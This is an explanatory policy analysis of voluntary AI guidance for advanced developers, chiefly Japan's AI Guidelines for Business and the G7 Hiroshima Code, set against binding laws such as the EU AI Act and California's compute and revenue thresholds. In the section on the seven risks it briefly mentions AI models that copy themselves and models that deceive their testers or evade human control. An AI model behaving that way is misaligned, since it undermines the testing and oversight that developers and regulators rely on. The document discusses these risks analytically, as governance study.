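# Extra duties for developers of advanced AI in voluntary guidance: risk mitigation, fair competition and the comparison with binding law

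## Background: voluntary guidance and its two tiers

Governments that want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) safely can pass a law or publish voluntary guidance. Several have chosen guidance for now, and some of that guidance has two tiers. The lower tier consists of principles for every firm that builds, sells or uses AI. The upper tier adds duties for the few firms that develop the most advanced systems, because those systems may pose dangers that ordinary business applications do not, such as helping people design weapons or attack computer networks.

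Japan offers the clearest case of two-tier voluntary guidance. Its main text is *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) ("Japan's Guidelines"), issued by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (the economy ministry). It sets out ten principles for all firms, including fair competition, and refers developers of advanced AI to the Hiroshima Code, a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 issued in October 2023. Reducing risk can conflict with keeping markets open, because testing and security cost money, and large firms can usually afford them more easily than small ones. Can a voluntary upper tier such as the Hiroshima Code reduce risk without distorting competition, and how does it compare with binding law that has the same aim?

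### Soft law, binding law and co-regulation

Soft law means published rules or principles for conduct that are not legally binding. Japan's Guidelines are an example, and the ministries themselves call them "non-binding soft law". Binding law imposes duties that an authority or a court can enforce. The European Union's AI Act of June 2024, for example, prohibits some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulators can fine companies that break its rules.

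Co-regulation combines the two. The law sets the goal, and industry writes the details or helps to write them. For example, the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how they can do so. Independent experts chaired the drafting of that code, and AI companies took part alongside academics and civil society groups. A company may decline to sign the Code of Practice, but it still has to meet the duties in the Act. The Hiroshima Code is also voluntary, but it has no such statute behind it.

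The two ministries argue in the preface to the Guidelines that legislation lags behind a fast-moving technology and that detailed rules might inhibit innovation. They therefore preferred soft law that states goals and leaves the means to firms. Their argument is stronger against detailed statutes than against binding law in general, because a legislature can also enact a goal and leave the means open, as in co-regulation.

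### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, under Japan's presidency, to study international rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code). Ministers met in September and a wider group of interested parties met in October. On October 30 the leaders issued two documents for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, a term that covers the most advanced foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many applications) and generative AI systems. One document lists eleven guiding principles. The other, the Hiroshima Code, sets out actions under the same eleven headings and explains each at greater length.

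On December 1, 2023, the G7's digital ministers added the second tier, a set of principles for all AI actors, and joined the documents into one policy framework. (Accounts differ on the date. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronicle by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, dates the framework to October 30 in its background paragraph and to December in its timeline.) The ministers took the eleven principles for advanced developers and asked all other actors to apply them "when and as relevant and appropriate". They also added a twelfth on responsible use, which covers digital literacy and sharing information about vulnerabilities.

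The G7 first wrote the guidance for the most advanced developers and later extended it to the rest of the industry. Parts of it don't suit these other organisations well. The first principle, for example, concerns measures to find and reduce risks throughout development, but a shop that uses a supplier's chatbot has little or no development process. The ministers acknowledged that only organisations developing advanced systems can apply some of the elements.

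The G7 also presented the Code as provisional. Its preamble, in the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, describes the text as "voluntary guidance" and calls on organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Each jurisdiction may carry out the actions in its own way. In the preamble, the G7 also promised to develop monitoring tools, a task its ministers gave to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, at a meeting in Trento in March 2024. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. The final version, the Reporting Framework, opened in February 2025, and organisations use it to describe publicly how they follow the Code.

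Support for the process has spread well beyond the G7. Japan launched a Friends Group of sympathetic governments in May 2024, and CAIDP counted 66 countries and regions in it by March 2026. Membership shows diplomatic backing but is little evidence of what companies do.

### Japan's Guidelines

Japan had been drafting AI principles for years before the G7 summit in Hiroshima. It proposed principles for AI research and development to the G7 in April 2016, and in March 2019 it adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which set out the values that AI should serve. Its ministries also produced three more practical documents. The communications ministry wrote the AI R&D Guidelines for developers and the AI Utilization Guidelines for users. The economy ministry wrote the Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which gave companies action goals and hypothetical examples.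 A firm that both built and used AI therefore had three documents to consult.

In April 2024 the ministries merged the three earlier documents into one and asked businesses to use it instead. According to their *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026), they consulted about a hundred experts from companies, research and civil society, and took public comments. They drew on texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and the United States. They also built in the results of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 had issued a few months earlier, and this brought the two-tier design into Japanese guidance.

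The ministries treat the Guidelines as a "living document" and revise them as the technology changes. Version 1.2, of March 31, 2026, adds material on AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) and on physical AI such as autonomous robots. According to a summary by the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the societal ones, among other changes, because assessing it is partly a legal and ethical matter. A Japanese statute to promote AI research and use took full effect in September 2025. Under that statute, the government adopted another guideline in December 2025, which also aims to encourage voluntary effort but is separate from the Guidelines for Business.

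The main part of the Guidelines covers the "why" and the "what". The "why" is a society that respects dignity, diversity and sustainability, values that come from the 2019 Social Principles. The "what" is a list of principles. An appendix covers the "how" with practical examples, checklists and advice on contracts.

The ministries also sort firms by role. A developer builds AI models and systems, a provider puts them into products or services, and a business user uses them in its work. One firm can hold several roles. Oh-Ebashi points out that a company that further trains an existing model and sells a service based on it counts as both developer and provider. The guidance is not addressed to private individuals who use AI outside business or to anyone who only supplies data.

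Ten common principles apply to all three roles. Seven concern a firm's own conduct: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Firms are to pursue the other three in cooperation with society: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The ministries add points for each role to many principles. Under safety, a developer should handle training data properly and look for ways to limit harm in unexpected conditions, while a provider should stay within the range of use that the developer has set. A business user should follow the provider's instructions and check the system's output before relying on it.

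The material on advanced systems sits on top of this general structure.

| Addressees | Material | Place in the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All firms that develop, provide or use AI in business | Basic philosophies, ten common principles, advice on internal governance | Part 2, sections A–C and E |
| Developers, providers and business users separately | Additional points for each role | Parts 3, 4 and 5 |
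| Firms in any role, for advanced AI systems | Twelve Hiroshima principles for all AI actors | Part 2, section D |
| Developers of advanced AI systems | Hiroshima Code, with eleven actions, and the Reporting Framework | End of Part 3 |

The scope of the third row is uncertain because the ministries describe it in two ways. In the provisional English translation of the Guidelines, they address the twelve principles to "business operators involved in all AI systems", but their outline lists the same section under matters related to advanced systems. The wording of the Hiroshima principles favours the narrower reading, since it covers the design, provision and use of advanced AI systems. On that reading, the twelve principles apply to a bank that runs a customer service on one of the most advanced models, while a bank with only a simple fraud filter has just the general material to consider.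 Neither bank belongs to the upper tier unless it also develops an advanced system.

The ministries justify the overall approach by arguing that a firm's effort should match the level of risk, because too many precautions could discourage the use of AI or reduce its benefits. The upper tier for the most advanced developers fits this idea imperfectly. The ministries tie risk to how a firm uses AI in a given field, but entry to the upper tier depends on how advanced the system is. A simple program that screens job applicants can seriously harm many people and still remain in the lower tier.

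### Other voluntary texts for advanced developers

The Hiroshima Code belongs to a series of voluntary texts for the same small group of companies. The main others, by date, are these:

- July 2023: seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House, as the law firm Crowell reported in *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023).
- September 2023: Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI systems.
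- May 2024: sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2026: six companies and President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on internal controls and outside audits.
- November 2026: six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
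- December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and others backed the ten Dumfries House Principles, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A British nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them after a meeting that King Charles III had convened.

The early texts closely resemble one another. The White House commitments covered testing before release, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, labels for AI-generated content, and the sharing of information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's note on a second round of signatures that September. All of these reappear in the Hiroshima Code a few weeks later, some in similar wording. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies undertake to join a forum where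 they can "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards", and the Code uses almost the same words. The G7's drafters probably worked from the American text, so the two should not count as independent judgments about what developers of advanced AI ought to do.

The lists of signatories overlap much less. The six companies in the Joint Commitment were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China signed it, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. A copy published the day after the signing, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company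 Sakana AI, leaving nine governments and nine companies.

The two documents also differ on future law. In 2023 the G7 offered the Hiroshima Code as interim guidance while governments worked on more lasting rules. The Joint Commitment's signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and Congress is at an impasse.

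## What makes an AI system "advanced"

The voluntary texts address the same small group of companies but define it in different ways, and legislation defines it differently again. Some definitions compare a system with its rivals or describe what it can do, while others depend on how much computation was used to train it or how large the firm is. The same model can therefore fall in the upper tier in the European Union but not in California.

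### Comparison with other models

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers guidance to developers of "the most advanced AI systems", a group defined by comparison with other systems that includes "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The Code sets no numerical threshold, lists no models and gives no procedure for doubtful cases. Japan's Guidelines repeat the definition, credit it to the Hiroshima Process and do not clarify it further. The definition is also ambiguous, because "most advanced" may or may not apply to "generative AI systems". If it does not, every image generator is an advanced system, however simple. The Code's purpose favours the narrower reading, in which only the most advanced generative systems are included.

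The White House commitments of 2023 gave companies a more definite point of comparison. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), the July version covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and named several existing models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments did not cover the named models themselves. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would by now cover a great many models, whereas the other reading limits them to models that beat every rival at launch.

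When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This version is easier to apply because a company knows its own products. But a weak developer takes on the duties whenever it improves on its previous best, even if the new model is far behind the leaders. Meanwhile, a leading developer can release a model slightly weaker than its flagship without taking on any duties for it. Some signatories largely did not develop models, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments target particular companies or a particular layer of the supply chain.

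### Capabilities

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 used a definition based on what a system can do, regardless of how it was developed. The commitments cover highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). This standard is relative, because it rises whenever a rival releases a more capable model.

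The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems, so a signatory that has none has promised little for now. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI and Google, but also IBM, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. A company's signature does not show that it had a model the commitments covered.

A capability test could instead be absolute, based on whether a system can, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon, whatever rival systems can do. The Seoul text uses this idea at a later stage, where each signatory is to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and may define them by capability. An absolute test fits the aim of reducing risk better than a ranking does, but a developer can apply it only once there is a model to test.

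### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the EU law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The law's criterion for the upper tier is "high impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and South Korea set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

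A common rule of thumb gives a quick estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, from which it learns. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion). The table adds three more hypothetical models.

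| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over 10^25 (EU)? | Over 10^26 (California, New York, South Korea)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion, of which 50 billion are active for each token | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

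As the last row shows, a model's total parameter count can be misleading. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate includes only these active parameters.

The formula also leaves out computing done after the main training run. California's statute counts computing used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Fine-tuning is further training on selected material, and in reinforcement learning a model learns from scores on its own attempts. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model spent another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on such work, the model would reach California's threshold.

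The four thresholds are at different stages:

- **European Union:** The rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).
- **California:** The state enacted its law in September 2025. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.
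- **New York:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's compute test almost word for word.
- **South Korea:** The AI Basic Act has applied since January 22, 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

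To fall into the binding upper tier of South Korea's law, a model must meet a compute criterion, represent the state of the art, and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights, as Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model in any country met all three conditions.

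### Size of the firm

California adds a revenue test to the compute test. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York first based this inner threshold on compute. It switched to California's revenue figure in its March amendment, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

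Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger and an imperfect measure of resources. Money from investors is not revenue, so a new laboratory could raise billions of dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and still escape the heavier duties until its sales reached the threshold. A parent company's revenue counts because affiliates are firms under common control, but a minority investor's revenue does not.

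### Hard cases

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it acquires some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model in the table is distilled from a leading model. It counts as frontier AI under the Seoul definition if it performs as well as the best models, but it probably does not count under a compute test, because the larger model was trained in a separate project. The EU does count computation used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the outputs usually takes far less computation than training the larger model did.

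New York's legislators addressed this gap but later removed the provision that did so. An early bill text from the New York State Senate covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The definitions that replaced it the following March do not mention distillation. A company that distils its own large model still has duties for the large model, but a rival that distils the same model may have none.

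Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and fine-tune it by training it further, which raises a question about who is responsible. In California, the original training run counts towards the model's total computing power, so a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. But the person who fine-tunes it is a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a small firm that does a modest amount of fine-tuning is not a frontier developer.

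Elsewhere, the status of a firm that modifies a model depends on how much it changes. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the firm generally counts as the model's provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. South Korea's non-binding guidelines have a broader test. According to Eichen, a firm can become responsible if it retrains at least a third of the parameters, or if its fine-tuning changes the model's scope or risk profile. The second condition can cover a modification that removes a model's safeguards using little compute, which a compute test would miss. Japan's Guidelines include further training in a developer's role, so a firm that fine-tunes one of the most advanced open-weight models could belong to their upper tier.

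Software can also make an ordinary model far more capable without further training. Agent software lets a model use tools, keep notes, check its work and carry out a long task in steps. None of this adds to training compute, so it does not move the model across the training-compute threshold, and the company that builds the software does not become a frontier developer. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that New York's definition excludes companies that only build applications on models developed by others. The voluntary texts cover agents better. The Hiroshima Code applies to systems, and the G7 lists "system interaction and tool use" among the matters to consider in testing. The Seoul definition covers "models or systems". Either could apply to a modest model inside a very capable agent.

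A developer some months behind the leaders is the hardest case for a relative test. Its new model may do everything that the best model did a year earlier, including whatever made that model dangerous, yet fall outside the Seoul definition because the leaders' newer models are more capable. South Korea's state-of-the-art condition has the same effect. The Hiroshima wording may or may not cover such a model, since nobody has said how many models can be "most advanced" at once. A compute threshold treats both models alike, provided that the later one needed as much computation. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also found that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

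Some companies may keep their strongest models for internal use. The Hiroshima Code covers these models in principle, since organisations should apply it to "all stages of the lifecycle", but its call for public reports concerns new releases. California and New York define a frontier developer by training, so a company enters the upper tier before it releases anything. Both states also expressly address risks from internal use. The EU's duties attach mainly to models that a company places on the market. Eichen describes a developer under South Korea's law as an entity that "develops and provides AI", so a purely internal model probably falls outside that law.

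### Keeping pace or giving certainty

The California statute requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are useful for judging all these tests, and a relative test does badly on all three. A developer cannot know at the start of a training run how its model will compare with rivals' models at release, and "overall more powerful" has no agreed measure. Firms therefore classify themselves, and outsiders can seldom show that a firm was wrong. The advantage of a relative test is that nobody has to revise its wording as technology advances.

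A developer can tell in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. Outsiders find this harder to check because they often have to estimate how much compute was used. In April 2026, a public database from the research group Epoch AI showed twelve notable models above the EU threshold, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website.

A fixed computing threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better training methods can allow a model to become dangerously capable with less computation and stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold addresses the first problem but makes the second worse.

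The EU's threshold has drawn criticism mainly for catching too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The European Commission can change the threshold fairly easily, through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 it had still not committed to a change.

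Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism. This mechanism would let a developer show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the upper tier. The Act already allows such arguments in exceptional cases, so the mechanism matters most if it makes them easier to bring. It would help with models that the threshold covers needlessly, but not with dangerous models below it.

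In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, called South Korea's planned compute threshold blunt and preferred oversight based on performance. Such oversight could cover distilled models and capable agents, which compute thresholds tend to miss. But regulators would need reliable tests of dangerous abilities and a way to decide which developers must run them. Compute seems better suited to selecting models for close testing than to deciding which developers carry further duties. A regulator could select models above a compute threshold, with the power to add others below it, and then assign further duties based on the test results.

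### The line between competitors

Under each of these definitions, some competitors also have different duties. Two firms may sell similar services to the same customers, but only one may have to pay for the extra testing, security and reporting because its model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and its rival's took 0.9 × 10^25. Developers near a threshold have a reason to stay just below it, either by training more efficiently, which is harmless, or by distilling another company's larger model.

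Governments know that the choice of threshold affects their own industries. According to Bertuzzi's 2025 report, France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. That is an industrial policy reason, unrelated to whether the models are dangerous. California's revenue test favours young firms more openly, although that does not mean such thresholds protect small companies.

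Under the Hiroshima Code, developers in effect decide for themselves whether their systems are among the most advanced. A developer that counts its system as one of them takes on costs that a similar rival can avoid, without breaking any rule, by reading the same words more narrowly. The label also has commercial value, since a company may like to appear at the frontier, so it may attract firms that have few relevant duties to perform.

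## What the extra duties ask developers to do

A developer that places its system in the upper tier takes on eleven actions under the Hiroshima Code, from testing the system to protecting personal data. The G7 asks developers to carry them out "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", so a more dangerous system calls for more effort, but it leaves developers to judge the danger themselves.

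The wording varies in strength, even within a single action. Developers "should" monitor their systems for misuse after release, but the G7 only encourages them to consider paying outsiders who find flaws.

### The eleven actions

**Testing before release (Action I).** Developers should look for risks throughout development and reduce those they find. They should combine several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system cause harm. Developers should run some tests themselves and have independent outsiders run others, in secure environments and at several points, especially before release. They should record their datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later trace how a problem arose. The aim is a system that poses no "unreasonable risks", but the G7 does not define that phrase, or say who counts as independent or how much access outside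 testers should have.

**Monitoring after release (Action II).** The G7 asks developers to watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and to respond to them. It suggests rewards, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses responsibly. It also encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents and work with others to fix the causes.

**Public reports (Action III).** Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release and keep it up to date. The report should describe the system's abilities and important limits, and the tests for safety, security, societal and human rights risks. It should also give the red-teaming results and discuss effects such as bias or loss of privacy. It should be clear enough for customers to use the system properly. The G7 does not define "significant", so a developer could greatly improve a model through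 many small updates without counting any of them as a significant release.

**Sharing information (Action IV).** The G7 asks developers to share information with one another and with governments, civil society and academia, including evaluation reports and information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. It also asks that this reporting protect intellectual property, which gives developers a ready reason to withhold details. Some exchanges between rivals can also raise questions under competition law.

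**Governance policies (Action V).** This action concerns the organisation more than any one model. It asks developers to write, publish and regularly update risk management policies, and to train staff in their duties under them. Where appropriate, developers should also publish privacy policies covering personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs.

**Security (Action VI).** Developers should protect their model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets against intruders and disloyal staff. Anyone who copies the weights (a model's parameters) can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers should store them in a secure environment with limited access and review their protections regularly. As a rough standard, the G7 says a firm's efforts to detect insider threats should be consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. A firm that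 protects its trade secrets poorly could easily meet that standard.

**Content provenance (Action VII).** Where technically feasible, developers should help people identify AI-generated content, for example with a watermark that software can detect. The data attached to the content should name the service or model that made it but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's system.

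**Safety research (Action VIII).** Developers should prioritize research that reduces risks and investment in effective measures against them.

**Public-benefit uses (Action IX).** Developers should prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably the climate crisis, global health and education. They should also support digital literacy and work with community groups to choose which problems to address. Unlike most of the other actions, which concern building systems safely, this one concerns which systems to build. It's hard to say what would breach it, because almost any general-purpose model can help a doctor or a teacher.

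**Technical standards (Action X).** The G7 encourages developers to help write international standards and to use them where appropriate, including standards for watermarks, testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. Common standards could make developers' test results easier to compare, which the Code alone does not do.

**Data protection (Action XI).** In the heading, the G7 tells developers to protect personal data and intellectual property, but the explanation mostly uses the weaker word "encouraged". Developers are to respect privacy and copyright, and to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias. Suitable measures include testing whether a system reveals confidential data. The G7 adds that developers should comply with applicable law, which they are already required to do.

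### The seven risks

Action I also lists seven risks that developers should consider, "as appropriate", when they design tests. Most fit one of three classes, though the G7 does not sort them. Societal risk is harm to groups, institutions or public life. Safety risk is harm to life, health, property or the environment from what a system does or enables. Security risk is harm from an attack on a system, its theft, or its use in attacks.

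| Risk in Action I | Main class | Overlap with another class |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safety | Security: someone uses the system to prepare an attack |
| Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws | Security | Safety: an attack shuts down a hospital |
| Harm to health or safety, including through control of machines or interference with critical infrastructure | Safety | Security: an intruder takes control of the system |
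| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Safety | Security: a copy on outside computers is beyond the developer's protections |
| Harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law | Societal | Safety: a biased medical system gives some patients worse care |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation | Societal | Security: a hostile state uses the system in a campaign against another country |
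| A chain reaction that affects a whole city, field of activity or community | Depends on the trigger | Any: the risk concerns the scale of harm |

A single incident can fall into all three classes. Suppose criminals use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, shut down its network and publish thousands of patient records. The attack is a security matter, the missed treatments are a safety matter, and the publication of the records harms a whole community. If a developer gives each class to a different team, the cybersecurity team may test whether the model can break into a network while the health team tests only the medical advice it gives, so neither team considers how a break-in would affect patients.

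Japan's ministries divide risks differently. Their *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) defines technical risks as those mainly associated with AI systems themselves, such as false outputs or attacks that corrupt training data, and societal risks as existing risks that AI may also cause or amplify. The societal class is much wider than the one in the table and includes accidents that endanger life. Biased output counts as technical, but discriminatory output has counted as societal since the March 2026 revision. The same hiring system could easily produce both, since a statistical bias against women becomes discrimination when a firm rejects women because of it. The Japanese list also includes the concentration of data and profits, an economic concern missing from the G7's list of seven.

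The G7's list, which dates from October 2023, covers models that copy themselves but not models that deceive their testers or evade human control in other ways. Such behaviour would make all the other tests less reliable. Developers could still test for it under their general duty to identify risks.

### Action VIII and the meaning of "prioritize"

Action VIII contains little that anyone could check. The G7 tells developers to "prioritize research" and "prioritize investment" but sets no amount, share of the budget or deadline. It also gives no test for whether a measure against risk is "effective".

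The G7 asks developers to prioritize research on risk but does not say what that research should come before. It might have to come before research that makes models more capable, or before other spending in general. On the weakest reading, a developer only has to put its more important safety projects ahead of its less important ones, which almost any firm with a safety team does.

Even with full accounts, people could disagree about whether a developer complies. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research and development in one year, including $100 million on reducing risks, and $20 billion the next year, including $150 million on reducing risks. Its spending on reducing risks has grown by half, but has fallen from 1 percent to 0.75 percent of the total. The developer could say that it gave this research a higher priority, and a critic could say the opposite, because the wording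 of Action VIII supports both readings.

Action VIII also gives developers wide choice over research topics. Its heading covers societal, safety and security risks, but the examples are almost all societal: democratic values, human rights, the protection of children, privacy, bias and disinformation. The G7 also mentions environmental and climate impacts, but no specific safety or security problem, such as detecting dangerous abilities or preventing the theft of weights. A developer could therefore spend its whole Action VIII research budget on bias and still cite the G7's examples in support.

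To provide better evidence, a developer could start by publishing how much money, staff and computing power it devotes to reducing risk, both in total and as a share of its resources, over several years. It would need a stable definition of this work, because some research, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, can make the model both safer and easier to sell. A firm that counted all such research could report a very large safety budget.

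Records of decisions would come closer to showing that a developer "prioritizes" in the ordinary sense of the word. They could show, for example, that managers gave scarce computer chips to a safety team and delayed a product as a result. Firms rarely publish such records, but an outside auditor could examine them in confidence. For the part about investment, the developer could show what a measure achieved. If 80 of 1,000 attempts at misuse succeeded before a new safeguard and 10 succeeded afterwards, the investment had some effect, at least against the methods tested. A list of research papers is the easiest evidence to produce, but it shows only that some research took place.

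In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the research team had never received such a share. People could compare the pledge with what happened because it contained a figure, but they cannot do the same with Action VIII.

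### The change in Japan's wording

Japan's Guidelines bring the Code to the attention of Japanese firms, and the ministries changed the wording in the latest revision. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) states that developers of advanced systems "should comply with" the Code, while version 1.2 states that they "are encouraged to refer to" it. Version 1.2 was still the latest in August 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers' newsletter on Japanese AI law, *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

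Both English texts are provisional translations, but the Japanese confirms the change. A marked-up comparison of the two versions from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications shows that the ministries replaced *junshu subeki de aru* ("should comply") with *sanshō suru koto ga nozomashii* ("it is desirable to refer to"). Referring to the Code is also less demanding than complying with it, because a developer can refer to it and still decide against half of its actions.

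The English text of version 1.1 also misplaces the notes on Actions VIII to XI. Each appears one heading too early, so advice about training data appears under the heading on technical standards. The Japanese text is better for comparing the versions in detail.

| Passage | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience for the twelve Hiroshima principles | Firms involved in advanced AI systems | All AI actors |
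| Wording for those principles | "Should comply" | "Should act in accordance with" |
| Wording for the Code, for advanced developers | "Should comply" | "Encouraged to refer to"; in Japanese, "it is desirable to refer to" |
| Text of the Code in Part 3 | Only points that go beyond the general principles | The Code's eleven actions in full |

The ministries thus widened the audience for the general principles while softening the wording on the Code. In the Japanese, "all" can modify either the systems or the firms, which helps to explain the puzzling phrase "business operators involved in all AI systems" in the translation. The sections for providers and business users are clearer. Version 1.1 addressed only those that handle advanced systems. The ministry's comparison shows that version 1.2 addresses all AI actors, although the principles still concern advanced systems.

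Under the revision, advanced developers still "should" follow the general principles because they are AI actors too, and eleven of these principles closely match the headings of the Code. The softer wording affects the detail under those headings, including the seven risks and the contents of transparency reports. For example, a developer should still invest in robust security, but the ministries only consider it desirable for the developer to consult the passage on limiting access to model weights.

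The ministries also removed compliance wording from a heading. Version 1.1 referred readers to an appendix section called "Matters to be observed in developing advanced AI systems". In version 1.2, the section has the same name as the Code.

*AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the ministries' summary of the revision, does not explain the softer wording. It records only that they partly changed which Hiroshima documents the Guidelines refer to. The ministries may have wanted to match the G7, which calls the Code voluntary guidance rather than something developers "should comply" with. Other edits fit this explanation, because the ministries replaced much of their own paraphrase with the G7's text. But in version 1.2 they still expect developers that comply with the Code to take part in the Reporting Framework, and the Japanese text adds that providers can answer most of the Framework's questions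 too.

Neither version was binding, so the March 2026 change did not remove any legal duty. The change matters more to customers, investors and journalists. Before it, they could tell developers of advanced AI in Japan that their government said they should comply with the Code. Now they can cite only a recommendation to consult the Code.

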